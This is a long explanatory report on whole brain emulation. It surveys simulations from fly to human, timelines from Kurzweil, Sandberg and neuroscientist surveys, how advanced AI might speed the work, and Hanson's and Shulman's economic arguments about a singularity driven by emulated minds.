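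Other programmers added a flexible artificial network on top of the connectome and trained that network to play a video game. Some trained the connectome itself, adjusting its connections until it played well. In the first case, the added network can learn the game with little help from the connectome, and in the second, the connections no longer have the strengths they had in the fly. Success at a video game is a bad sign in a supposed upload, because a real fly cannot play one.

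### Zebrafish

A young zebrafish has about 100,000 neurons and a transparent brain, so researchers can watch activity across most of it. ZAPBench, a public benchmark from 2025, uses the two-hour recording of 70,000 zebrafish neurons mentioned earlier. The fish was held still but could move its tail, and it responded to moving patterns, flashes and other visual scenes in nine tasks. Programs receive part of the recording and must predict what the neurons do next. The developers hold back one task to test whether a program can predict activity in a situation it was not trained on.

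The best results are still limited. A neural network that worked directly on the video of the brain did better than programs that followed individual neurons when both were given a short stretch of earlier activity, but the two performed about equally well with a longer stretch. Predictions for the unfamiliar task became less accurate the further ahead they went. Training on two other fish first did not help. The recording captures about one image per second, so even a perfect score would not show that a program could predict individual spikes.

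ZAPBench will become more useful when the connectome of the same fish is ready, because modellers could then test whether adding the wiring improves the predictions. In September 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues expected the connectome in about a year. Another team has already imaged and automatically traced a whole young zebrafish brain, but correcting the errors by hand will probably take a few more years.

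One smaller study suggests that knowing the wiring will help in simulating brains. Ashwin Vishwanathan and colleagues mapped about 3,000 neurons in the part of one fish's brainstem that keeps the eyes steady, and built a very simple model from the connections. The model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons in 20 other fish respond to the position of the eyes.

### Mouse cortex

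There is no working model of a whole mouse brain, because there is no connectome to base it on. The most detailed models cover a patch of cortex. The Allen Institute's model of the visual cortex takes its connections from statistics about which types of cell tend to connect. The researchers adjusted the strengths of these connections until the activity matched recordings from mice, then simulated the model's responses to moving stripes and compared them with those of real neurons. Versions with simple and detailed neurons gave consistent results. Independent experiments later confirmed some of the model's predictions about how the cortex is wired.

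In 2023, however, another study found that the model's good match to one kind of recording did not extend to another, the pattern of electric currents across the layers of the cortex. This often happens with fitted models. To correct the mismatch, the researchers had to change the model's connection strengths and add feedback from other areas.

Eric Wang and colleagues trained a deep neural network on 900 minutes of recordings from about 67,000 neurons in mice watching films. The network then predicted how the neurons would respond to new films. To adapt it to another mouse, the researchers kept the core of the network and retrained only the parts that handle input and output. Such a model could save a laboratory many experiments. It is a simulation rather than an emulation, because the researchers did not try to copy the brain's wiring and nothing in the model has to correspond to a particular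 synapse.

### From rat cortex to a whole human brain

The Blue Brain Project, which Henry Markram started in Switzerland in 2005, was the most ambitious attempt to build a brain from detailed cell models. Its largest recent model represents a piece of rat cortex with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. The researchers had no connectome, so they filled a virtual block of tissue with realistic neurons and connected cells whose branches came close. They then removed connections until the density of synapses matched that of real tissue.

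The model reproduces several laboratory experiments, including how a rat's cortex responds when something touches its whiskers. But the neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that such wiring is realistic only "in the statistical sense". It resembles the wiring that some rat might have, but no actual rat's memories could be found in it. The whisker test is also flawed because the model represents cortex outside the area that mainly handles whiskers.

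Markram also led the early years of the Human Brain Project, which ran from 2013 to 2023 with about €600 million, largely from the European Union. It set out to simulate a human brain within a decade but ended without doing so. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists protested about its aims and management, and it gradually became a programme for shared data and software.

Other groups have simulated very large numbers of neurons by using a simple model of each one. Tadashi Yamazaki and colleagues built a model of the human cerebellum with 68 billion neurons. It reproduced the activity behind a reflex that keeps the eyes on a moving scene, but ran 578 times slower than real time.

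Fudan University in Shanghai went further and simulated 86 billion neurons. The run used 14,012 graphics processors and 47.8 trillion synapses, according to *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022). The program updates every neuron once per millisecond, as *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) explains. Its speed depends on how active the neurons are, because each spike has to reach other neurons, many of them on other processors:

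| Average spikes per neuron per second | Times slower than life | Time to simulate five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 65 | 5.4 hours |
| 15 | 78.8 | 6.6 hours |
| 30 | 118.8 | 9.9 hours |

Faster hardware could close this gap, but it would not make the model a copy of anyone's brain. Schons reports that the wiring was extrapolated from an MRI scan of one of the researchers. Such a scan can show roughly how strongly two regions are linked, but it cannot show individual synapses. The model also has only about 560 synapses per neuron, which Schons considers five to ten times too few.

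As one check, the team inserted a small test network into the simulated brain and compared its activity with that of the same network on an ordinary computer. The comparison shows that the supercomputer calculated correctly, but it cannot establish whether a human brain would have produced the same activity. The run was an achievement in computing, and it suggests that processing power will not be the main obstacle to emulating a human brain.

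Stanford University announced another human-scale project in November 2026. Over five years, it plans to record the brains of roughly 100 people for about 140 hours each, or 14,000 hours in total, and use the recordings to train an artificial intelligence model. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that private donors are funding the project and that there are doubts about its feasibility and scientific value.

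The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes a project that combines a powerful MRI scanner, which locates brain activity to within about a millimetre, with magnetic sensors that track it millisecond by millisecond. It proposes that a model required to match both sets of data, as well as people's behaviour, could reveal activity in finer detail than either method records. The result might even rival recordings from electrodes inside the brain.

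Combining the two methods may work to some extent, since each provides information the other lacks, but it is very unlikely to work for single neurons. A cubic millimetre of human brain contains about 72,000 neurons on average, and countless different patterns of activity among them would produce the same signal outside the head. The Stanford model could become useful for studying brain disorders, but it would be a simulation and probably would not contain the 100 volunteers' memories.

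### What would count as an emulation?

The minimum requirements that Zanichelli and colleagues set for an emulation include nearly all of a brain's neurons and an accurate connectome. Most of the models fail at least one of these:

| Model | Share of the animal's neurons | Source of the wiring |
|---|---|---|
| BAAIWorm | 45% | Measured, with fitted strengths |
| Shiu's fly brain | About 91% | Measured |
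| Allen Institute's mouse cortex | 0.3% | Statistics on cell types |
| Blue Brain's rat cortex | About 2% | Closeness of branches |
| Fudan's human brain | 100% | Guessed from MRI |

Shiu's simulated fly brain comes closest to a minimal emulation. It passes the full report's threshold of 90% of the neurons, but a minimal emulation must also model the diversity of cell types. The simulated neurons differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit other neurons.

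The field has no agreed test of how accurate an emulation is. Zanichelli and colleagues want tests that go beyond predicting brain activity and include behaviour in a body and responses to deliberate disturbance. Together with the lessons of the digital sphinx, this suggests that a convincing emulation would have to do at least the following:

1. Predict the activity of neurons in situations that its designers did not use to fit it, with errors no larger than the animal's own variation from one trial to the next.
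2. Predict what happens when researchers silence or stimulate particular neurons.
3. Control a realistic body through a wide range of behaviour, without extra training for each task.
4. Do clearly better than the same program with scrambled wiring or another species' connectome.
5. Learn from experience as the animal does, over days as well as seconds.

The existing fly model has done well on the second test for two circuits. No model has passed all five for any animal.

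An emulation of a particular individual would have to pass a harder test, which researchers could try cheaply in flies. Even genetically identical flies differ in their lasting habits, such as whether they prefer to turn left or right. Researchers could record a fly's preference, map its brain and see whether the emulation turns the same way. They could also teach a fly to avoid a smell before scanning its brain. If the emulation avoided the smell without further training, the scan would have captured a memory.

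## Could a human brain be digitised in the 2030s?

A human brain probably won't be digitised in the 2030s unless artificial intelligence takes over much of the research first. Kurzweil expects people to link their brains to remote computers in the 2030s and to back themselves up then or soon afterwards. Most other forecasters put the first digitised human brain around the middle of the century or later, and even under an optimistic recent estimate, only a digitised mouse brain would be running in the 2030s. AI that could do the scientists' work might shorten the wait for a human brain to a few years or less, but growing cells and scanning the tissue under microscopes would still take time.

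### Kurzweil's timetable

Kurzweil began thinking about how to bring back the dead while mourning his father. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him telling Rolling Stone that a person is a "mind file" and that "we have no backup". His dates have moved a little over the years:

- In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he called the end of the 2030s a conservative estimate for successful uploading. He set the singularity at 2045, when the machine intelligence created in one year would be a billion times as powerful as all the human intelligence of 2005.
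- At a conference in New York in 2015, he predicted that tiny robots would connect people's brains to the cloud (remote computers reached over a network) in the 2030s, and that people would be able to back up their brains.
- In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he kept the cloud connection in the 2030s, but expected robots to copy the memories and personality of a living brain only in the early 2040s. By 2045, people would have multiplied their intelligence millions of times.

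In another version, which *Machines of Loving Grace* also quotes, people multiply their intelligence "a billion fold" by 2045 by merging with machines.

Only the backup would require digitising a brain. An implant user who asks a chatbot a question already has a weak link to the cloud. Kurzweil means a much stronger link, in which remote computers act as extra layers of the neocortex and contribute to the user's thinking.

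### The argument from exponential growth

Kurzweil bases these dates on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. Each stage of technology provides better tools for building the next, so, Kurzweil argues, the rate of progress itself grows exponentially. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes his best-known illustration, that the 21st century will bring 20,000 years of progress at the rate of its beginning. The number follows if the rate doubles every decade and each decade counts at the rate it reaches by its end:

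10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years

Counting each decade at its starting rate would give half as much.

For computers he expects much faster growth. In an interview with ACM Ubiquity (2006), he said that information technology doubles in power every year and would improve by a factor of a billion in 25 years. But 25 yearly doublings give only:

2²⁵ ≈ 34 million

A billionfold gain in 25 years takes about 30 doublings, or one every ten months. Kurzweil expects the doubling time to keep shrinking, and his forecast depends on this because growth at a constant rate would fall short.

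Exponential growth also makes errors in estimating the brain's computing needs seem minor. In 1999 Kurzweil estimated that a brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition?*, a 2026 memo, starts from 1.4 × 10¹⁹ for a fairly detailed emulation running in real time, 700 times as many. If computing power doubles every year, even an error that large would delay the forecast date by less than ten years.

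This reasoning works only for obstacles that more computing power can remove. If nobody knows how a type of synapse changes with experience, a faster computer won't make a simulation of it more accurate.

### The complexity brake

In October 2011 MIT Technology Review published *The Singularity Isn't Near*, in which Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that human-level AI would not arrive by 2045. According to AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that AI needs the right software as well as fast hardware. That software could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from duplicating a brain, or from building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three were unlikely to succeed in time.

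Their main reason was what they called the complexity brake. The deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. In *The Complexity Brake*, Kling quotes the passage where Allen and Greaves contrast a computer's billions of identical transistors with brain structures that evolution shaped individually for particular jobs. If Allen and Greaves are right, brain research will slow down during the period when Kurzweil's forecast requires it to speed up.

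Duplicating a brain would not avoid the complexity brake. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* highlights a comparison with a bird. A complete diagram of the bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, because a modeller would also have to know how the parts work together.

Kurzweil replied within days. In *Kurzweil responds* (2011), he complained that Allen appeared not to have read the book whose title he had borrowed. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post with long extracts from both sides, gives Kurzweil's more substantial points.

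Kurzweil answered the objection that his law is only an extrapolation by noting that the laws of thermodynamics also emerge from unpredictable events. The behaviour of a gas is highly predictable even though the path of each molecule is not. He argued that individual technologies reach their limits, as vacuum tubes did, but that this pressures researchers to find a replacement, and the overall trend continues.

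The comparison with a gas suits the computer industry better than brain emulation. A gas has so many molecules that their individual movements average out. According to Schons, only a few hundred people work on emulation. In a field that small, one cancelled project or lucky discovery can shift the date by years.

Kurzweil's best argument is that the genome holds only tens of millions of bytes of design information for the brain, far too little to specify 100 trillion connections one by one. The brain's design must therefore be highly repetitive, he argued, so scientists need to understand only the repeated patterns.

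This argument is reasonable for brains in general, but it does not help with backups. The 2026 memo estimates that describing all the synapses of one particular brain would take about 2 petabytes (2 × 10¹⁵ bytes). If the genome contributes 50 million bytes, the full description is 40 million times as large. Most of the difference, including the person's memories, must come from chance and experience. Kurzweil conceded that learning adds significantly to the information in a brain, but said the same is true of AI systems. However, AI developers can train a system on new data, whereas a backup has to contain what this person learned.

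He also denied proposing to simulate a whole brain "bottom up" without understanding its functions. He wanted to use scans to learn the brain's methods, which engineers could then use in AI. That is a sensible research programme, but it would produce a more intelligent machine without creating a mind file of any person.

### Who was right?

Allen and Greaves's prediction about AI has held up poorly. They thought that advanced software would first require a scientific understanding of human thought, but developers built large language models by training big networks on text, with very little help from neuroscience. Kurzweil (2005), in *So what is the singularity*, predicted that machine intelligence would match the range and subtlety of human intelligence within 25 years, which looks much more plausible in 2026 than it did in 2011.

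The complexity brake has held up well for the brain. Researchers have had the worm's wiring diagram since 1986, and the more they measure, the more signals they find that do not follow it. In 2009 Henry Markram said his team could build a human brain in a computer within ten years, and that it would then send a hologram to give a TED talk. Orbiter's *Unfulfilled Promises* noted on the tenth anniversary that he had not succeeded.

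Measurement has improved, though more slowly than Kurzweil's curves require. One of his principles is that the resolution of brain scans doubles every year. Suppose that in 2005 a scanner could resolve a cube one millimetre wide. If the volume of that cube had halved every year until 2026, its width would now be:

1 mm ÷ 2^(21/3) = 1 mm ÷ 128 ≈ 0.008 mm

The sharpest functional MRI machines resolve a little under half a millimetre, which is too coarse to pick out single cells in a living person. Non-invasive methods cover the whole brain only by giving up detail. Zanichelli and colleagues consider this trade-off fundamental and doubt that such scanners will ever resolve single cells, which would put a recording of every neuron in a human brain "permanently out of reach".

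Invasive recording has done better. Schons puts the best experiments of the 1980s at about five cells, each measured 200 times a second, or 1,000 measurements per second. Today's best optical methods make 20 million, a 20,000-fold gain in about 40 years, or a doubling every 2.8 years. Recording a human brain would require another 860,000-fold increase, which would take about 55 years at the same pace.

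Connectome mapping offers some support for Kurzweil's point about replacement technologies, as newer methods such as protein barcodes and PATHFINDER have cut the expected cost of mapping a mouse brain about a hundredfold. But digitising a brain requires understanding as well as data, and so far the complexity brake has slowed understanding far more than data collection.

### Forecasts from computing power

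Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap dates only the hardware. The two estimated how many calculations an emulation would need at each level of detail, then extended past trends to find the first year in which a million dollars would buy a fast enough computer. They used one trend for ordinary computers and a more optimistic one for supercomputers:

| Level of detail | Calculations per second | Ordinary computers | Supercomputers |
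|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
| Electrical behaviour of each part of a neuron | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
| Proteins | 10²⁶ | 2093 | 2048 |
| Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 2201 | 2111 |

A billion-dollar project could start 19 years earlier on the first trend and 11 years earlier on the second. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if modelling the brain at the electrical level is detailed enough, human emulations should be possible before mid-century.

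The first row can now be checked. For a billion dollars, the cautious trend, based on ordinary computers, gives 2023, and the optimistic trend, based on supercomputers, gives 2008. Frontier, an American supercomputer that cost about $600 million, passed 10¹⁸ calculations per second in 2022, so the cautious trend was almost exactly right and the optimistic one was about 14 years too early. On the cautious trend, a billion dollars would buy enough computing power for the electrical level in 2049.

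Better programming might make that wait unnecessary. Most neurons are silent at any given moment, so a program can save a lot of computation by updating each synapse only when a spike arrives. The memo estimates that such a program could emulate a human brain in real time on 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with so many needed mainly to hold all the synapses in memory. Large AI companies already own more chips than that.

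Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) adds scanning and neuroscience. A Monte Carlo model draws its uncertain inputs at random many times over and counts the results. In each of 100,000 runs, Sandberg's program did the following:

1. It chose a level of detail, centred on the electrical one, and a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion.
2. It drew a future path for computing power, which eventually levels off, and found the year in which the budget would buy enough.
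3. It picked a year within the next 30 for serious work on scanning to begin, and allowed around ten years for that work, give or take ten.
4. It drew a much more uncertain length of time for learning to turn a scan into a working model.
5. It took the latest of the three dates:

T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

The median date for an emulation was 2064. A quarter of the dates fell before 2053 and a quarter after 2080, and only 2.4% fell before 2040. These figures leave out the 20% of runs in which computers never became powerful enough. If those runs are counted as failures, the chance of an emulation by 2064 falls from 50% to 40%.

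The result depends heavily on the computing trend. An earlier version used older data and gave a median of 2059, with a 10% chance before 2040, but the hardware was never sufficient in 51% of its runs. A purely exponential trend gave a median of 2115, because it did not capture the faster progress in computing after 2000.

Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56% of the main model's runs. If the memo is right about chips, hardware is largely no longer a constraint and the median should be earlier. The date would then depend almost entirely on how long the scanning and the neuroscience take. Sandberg calls the neuroscience the hardest part to estimate and describes his inputs as his own guesses. He also warns that when neuroscience is the bottleneck, success could come suddenly after a long period of little apparent progress. Slow progress up to 2026 is therefore weaker evidence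 against an early date than it seems.

Sandberg's 2014 model gives a 50% chance of whole-brain emulation by 2064, assuming that it is achieved at all. Sandberg did not try to estimate the chance that emulation is impossible, for example because brains are not computable or because no scan can capture the relevant data. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, omits the assumption and wrongly attributes the estimate to the 2008 roadmap.

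### What researchers expect

Forecasts based on judgement vary even more. Eth, Foust and Whale (2014), in *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century*, considered four scenarios up to 2063 and thought the most likely was one in which emulation succeeds. Their two main uncertainties were whether engineers could develop tiny probes to collect data inside a living brain and whether the culture around the technology would be cooperative or competitive. Twelve years later, such probes are still in early tests in rodents, which counts against the paper's timetable.

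Neuroscientists as a group are much more pessimistic. Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 of them for *What are memories made of?* (2025). The median respondent expected an emulated roundworm around 2045, a mouse around 2065 and a human around 2125. About 70% agreed that long-term memories lie mainly in the pattern and strength of synapses, but the median respondent gave only about a 40% chance that a preserved brain's structure would be enough for a successful emulation. Many respondents therefore doubt that a scan of dead tissue, however quickly it is made, would contain everything an emulation needs.

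*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), which collected expert forecasts on conscious or potentially conscious machines, reports similar doubts. Its respondents cited the record of past projects and the limits of scanning and computing. They thought that emulations, if they ever arrive, will probably come in the distant future, after artificial general intelligence (AGI), or both. AGI means a machine that matches people across nearly all cognitive work.

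The most detailed recent forecast comes from Schons, who worked through the costs and bottlenecks of each stage and spoke to more than 50 researchers. With around $100 million of investment, a good emulation of a brain with under a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's, could arrive in three to eight years. If that succeeds, Schons expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions.

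Schons calls these dates optimistic and says the costs could easily be ten times higher. The mouse brain could take ten years longer and the human brain 20 to 50 years longer, which would extend the range for the human brain almost to 2100. The budget also assumes that prices will fall. At today's prices, the first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion.

| Forecast | Method | Date for a human brain | What the copy would be |
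|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2005 and 2024 | Exponential trends | End of the 2030s, later the early 2040s | A particular person |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Trends in computing power | Before 2050, if electrical detail is enough | Either kind, as the date covers only hardware |
| *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, 2014 | 100,000 random scenarios | Median 2064, if it ever happens | A particular brain |
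| Eth and colleagues, 2014 | Four scenarios | By 2063 in the likeliest one | A particular person |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2025 | Survey of 312 neuroscientists | Median around 2125 | Probably a particular person |
| *Futures with Digital Minds*, 2025 | Survey of experts | Not soon, and probably after AGI | Not specified |
| Schons, 2026 | Costs and bottlenecks of each stage | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later | A generic brain |

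The last column explains part of the disagreement. Schons expects modellers to combine data from many brains, because no single brain will provide enough, so the result would not have any one person's memories. Emulating a specific person is "yet another step up the speculation ladder". Zeleznikow-Johnston's survey was mainly about memory, so its respondents probably had a more demanding goal in mind. This difference is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because they also expected the worm to be emulated more than ten years after Schons expects the fly to be.

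Kurzweil's backups fall under the harder goal, so the late 2040s date, which is for a different goal, does not support them.

### Could more money bring the date forward?

Few people work on emulation, and spending on it is probably in the low tens of millions of dollars a year. According to the memo, an investment of $1 billion would equal 10 to 50 years of current spending. It would not produce that many years of progress, because laboratories take years to hire and train people, and some steps depend on the results of others.

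Spending on the scale of the AI industry, at hundreds of billions of dollars, would help more, because it could pay for a human connectome even at today's prices. But the connectome might lack a protein marker that the model needs, and imaging would already have destroyed the brain. A sensible project would therefore digitise a mouse brain first, however much money it had.

### How fast could advanced AI do it?

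AI already speeds up the work, as PATHFINDER does for tracing neurons. The memo asks how long emulation would take if AI went much further and removed every obstacle except the physical ones. Three steps would remain, largely one after another:

1. **Learn how neurons work and change (3 to 12 months).** Laboratories grow human neurons, stimulate them, and then preserve them to see what has changed inside. Each batch takes one to three months to mature. At least two batches are necessary, one to work out the rules and one to check them.
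2. **Test the method on mice (2 to 4 months).** Scientists scan at least one mouse brain, run it as a program and compare its behaviour with that of real mice. Each failure costs weeks or months.
3. **Scan a human brain (2 to 4 months).** Thousands of machines prepare and image the tissue in parallel.

These ranges add up to 7–20 months. The memo's own totals are about six months in a very optimistic case where nearly everything works first time, and more realistically over a year. Its summary allows for several years.

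The lower figures are hard to believe. Scanning a human brain would take about 16,000 microscope-years even with a fast microscope that nobody has built yet. To finish in two to four months, a project would need:

16,000 × 12 ÷ 4 = 48,000 microscopes

16,000 × 12 ÷ 2 = 96,000 microscopes

The world produces a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year. The parts might cost $50,000 to $100,000 per microscope, or $2.4 billion to $9.6 billion in all, so money would not be the main problem. But suppliers of lasers, cameras and precision stages would have to increase output more than a hundredfold while the neurons were still growing.

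Nobody knows how many experiments the first step would require, either. The memo estimates that a million measurements would cost around $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion, though an AI model, Claude, wrote most of the appendices that support such figures. Detailed simulations of molecules could replace some of the experiments. Simulations currently cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much per measurement, but a very capable AI might find much cheaper ways to run them.

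AI could shorten testing less than any other step. A small error in the rules of learning may take months to show, and recording a year of a living mouse's behaviour for comparison takes a year. Researchers could gather some of that data in advance. Without it, researchers who spent three months on mice would know little about how an emulated person might change over ten years. They could still produce a brain that works for a while, but it would be a poor backup.

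An AI might also invent a better scanner. The memo's author doubts this because any method has to extract petabytes of data from features about 15 nanometres wide, but admits not having tried hard to think of alternatives.

Schons is more sceptical about AI in general. The pipeline has dozens of interdependent steps, so a large gain in one does little for the total. Chemistry and physics limit the speed of work on tissue, and much of the skill involved takes years at the bench to acquire. Equipment is expensive, work on human brain tissue raises ethical questions, and a new discovery could suddenly make the task harder.

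The first of these objections can be put as a formula. Let P be the years of physical work, D the years of everything else, and s the factor by which AI speeds up everything else:

T = P + D ÷ s

Schons's optimistic date is about 22 years away, and 13 years remain until the end of 2039. Even if s were infinite, a human brain would be digitised by then only if physical work took less than 13 of the 22 years, or 59%. If the true date without AI were 2068, the limit would be 13 of 42 years, or 31%.

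Schons and the memo disagree less than they seem to, because Schons is thinking of today's laboratories with better software, while the memo assumes machines that outthink every scientist and can direct thousands of robots. With that much automation, physical work would take less time too, because robots could run many experiments at once, but growing a batch of neurons would still take a month or more.

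Whether a human brain could be emulated in the 2030s therefore depends mainly on when such AI arrives. The AI would have to arrive by the end of 2038 if the remaining work took one year, or by the end of 2034 if it took five. Kurzweil has long expected human-level AI in 2029, so his dates for backups are less far-fetched on his own assumptions than they look beside the neuroscientists' estimate of 2125. Without such AI, a human emulation before 2040 would have to come almost ten years earlier than in Schons's optimistic schedule, and even then the copy would probably be a generic brain.

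## Would digitised brains cause a singularity?

Human emulations could cause a singularity if they could learn from experience and if running one cost less than employing a person. At 2026 prices, one would cost about $40,000 an hour to run, so the first few would barely affect the economy. But computing may be far cheaper by the time anyone can emulate a human brain, and the change could then come quickly.

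### From one copy to an explosion

Suppose that a company has a working emulation of a gifted engineer, which thinks and learns as the engineer did. The argument that a singularity would follow has five steps:

1. The company copies the emulation. Raising and training a human engineer takes over 20 years, but a copy can start work as soon as a computer is free.
2. It runs the copies on faster hardware. At ten times human speed, an engineer does a year's thinking in about five weeks.
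3. It saves each copy in a rested and alert state, and restarts it from that point when it tires.
4. It edits some copies and keeps any change that makes them better engineers.
5. Some copies design cheaper chips and more efficient emulation software. The same budget then pays for more copies, which finish the next round of research sooner.

The researcher Carl Shulman pointed out in the 2008 blog post *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* that the first emulation project would need highly skilled engineers, who would learn a great deal from the work. The project could then emulate those engineers and have the copies work on improving emulation.

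In 2010, Chalmers used emulation to argue that human-level AI is possible. He reasoned that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that an emulated brain would be a human-level AI. He then argued that human-level AI would lead to machines more intelligent than any person, and then to machines as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. This part of the argument requires an "extendible" method, which engineers can improve to get a more intelligent system. Emulation alone is not extendible, because a better brain scan only makes the copy more accurate. Chalmers thought emulations might still speed up the path to greater intelligence if they ran fast, worked in large groups or allowed useful modifications.

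Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) says a machine could surpass people by thinking faster, by combining many minds, or by thinking better. Emulations would offer the first two without any editing. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to the book, mentions that emulations might be faster and more numerous than people without being much cleverer. It gives this as a possible reason for a slower take-off, but adds that the effect on the speed of take-off is unclear.

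### An economy of copies

The best-known forecasts of a world with emulations require only that minds become cheap, not that they become more intelligent. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson imagines that emulation arrives before human-level AI. A contract lawyer whose brain now runs as software considers copying herself. The copy would have to borrow money to buy its computer and repay the loan from its earnings. If she thinks it would still have a life worth living, she makes the copy. She keeps making copies until competition among them pushes their pay down to the least she would accept. Other lawyers must match that price or leave the trade, and a large fraction of all contract lawyers may end up as copies of her.

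Most people might refuse to be scanned and copied, but the few who agreed could fill almost any number of jobs, because their copies could train for other trades. Those willing to work for the least would multiply fastest. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects nearly all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of renting an emulation's hardware. He thinks this would happen once about 1,000 scanned people were competing for jobs and researchers had found about 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds. Biological people might be unable to live on such wages, but total wealth would rise, so those who owned shares or land could grow rich without working.

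Hanson's most dramatic growth forecasts come from history. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), he estimates that the human population doubled about every 250,000 years before farming, and that the farming population doubled every 900. Industrial output now doubles about every 15 years. Farming therefore made growth about 250 times as fast, and industry made it another 60 times as fast. A third jump of similar size would reduce the doubling time to:

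15 years ÷ 60 = 3 months

15 years ÷ 250 ≈ 3 weeks

Hanson's article gives a doubling time of "a week to a month", which is faster than these ratios allow. Two jumps are a weak basis for predicting a third. *The Age of Em* also estimates a doubling time of a few weeks, based partly on this trend and partly on how long present-day factories take to produce their own mass in goods.

### A more cautious growth model

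Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, starts from a standard equation for an economy's output, Y:

Y = A × Lᵅ × Kᵝ × Mᵞ

L is labour, M is ordinary computers, K is all other capital and A is the general level of technology. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. If a is the growth rate of technology, h that of the human population and p the rate at which computer prices fall, output grows at the rate:

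g = (a + αh + γp) ÷ (1 − β − γ)

Hanson sets a at 1% and h at 1.5%, and assumes that computer prices halve every two years, which makes p about 0.347. With only human workers, α is 0.25, β is 0.5 and γ is 0.02, so output grows by 4.3% a year. Once machines can do every job, companies can produce workers as fast as they produce computers. Labour's 0.25 then moves from α to γ:

g = (0.01 + 0.27 × 0.347) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) ≈ 0.45

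Output now doubles every 18 months. The first three rows of the table give Hanson's results, and the others apply the same equation to less favourable assumptions.

| Assumption | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| Human workers only | 16 years |
| Machines can do every job | 18 months |
| A fifth of labour's contribution still requires people | 27 months |
| Half of labour's contribution still requires people | 4 years |
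| Machines can do every job, but computer prices halve every five years | 3.4 years |
| Machines can do every job, but computer prices stop falling | 16 years |

The last row shows that most of the acceleration comes from falling computer prices. If each new copy cost as much as the one before, the economy would grow no faster than it does with human workers and ever cheaper computers. Wages in the model also halve every two years, because the price of computers does.

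Hanson calls these estimates conservative because they assume that technology improves at a fixed rate, however many copies work on it. In another version of the model, technology improves with production experience, and moving just 4% of labour's contribution to machines is enough to make the growth rate keep rising. A model this sensitive to small changes cannot settle whether digitised brains would cause a singularity, but it shows how rapid economic growth might begin to accelerate without levelling off.

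The rows in which people keep some of the work matter because an emulation in a data centre cannot do physical work, such as laying bricks, without a robot. Hanson assumes that emulations would have good robot bodies or control robots remotely. The review *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI* finds that full automation of production would sharply raise growth, but that automating research alone may not. Emulated scientists without capable robots might therefore make many discoveries but raise growth only moderately.

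The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), accepted emulation for the sake of argument but wrote that the reasoning in *The Age of Em* "simply isn't very rigorous". The book's predictions range from em religion to the cooling of em cities, so critics have plenty to object to. The growth model makes far fewer assumptions, the weakest being that copying an emulation is cheap.

### Groups of cooperating copies

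*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes how copies might become much more productive than the person they came from. People do their best work for only a small part of the day. An owner could save an emulation at its peak, start a copy from that point for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take under an hour.

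That is a one-off gain, but better training could bring gains that build on one another. The owner could teach thousands of copies by different methods, use the best as the starting point for the next generation, and delete the rest, which would be horrifying if the copies are conscious. Because an ordinary self-interested person would resist deletion, Shulman expects competition to favour "superorganisms", groups of related copies willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

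Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that ordinary contracts could deliver most of these benefits. A copy could agree before its creation that its life would end when it could no longer support itself financially. Hanson also thought that constantly returning to one saved version would slow innovation. Copies that work on different tasks learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind.

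Hanson's objection about learning is a good one, because research often requires months of accumulated knowledge. But the dispute is mainly about how copies would organise themselves, and a singularity would need only the extra productivity, whether it came from loyalty or contracts.

### What would one emulation cost?

According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the main hardware limits on simulating a mammal's brain are now memory and the speed of connections between chips, not raw processing power. *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition?*, the 2026 memo, turns this into a price. It assumes 170 trillion synapses and estimates that their strengths, connections and recent history would fill 3 to 5 petabytes. One of Nvidia's H100 chips has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so holding all of this would take:

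3 petabytes ÷ 80 gigabytes = 37,500 chips

5 petabytes ÷ 80 gigabytes = 62,500 chips

The memo's range of 10,000 to 40,000 chips is therefore somewhat optimistic. To reach the lower end, programmers would have to compress the data to between a quarter and a sixth of its size, perhaps by leaving out unimportant synapses. Newer chips with more memory would also reduce the number of chips needed.

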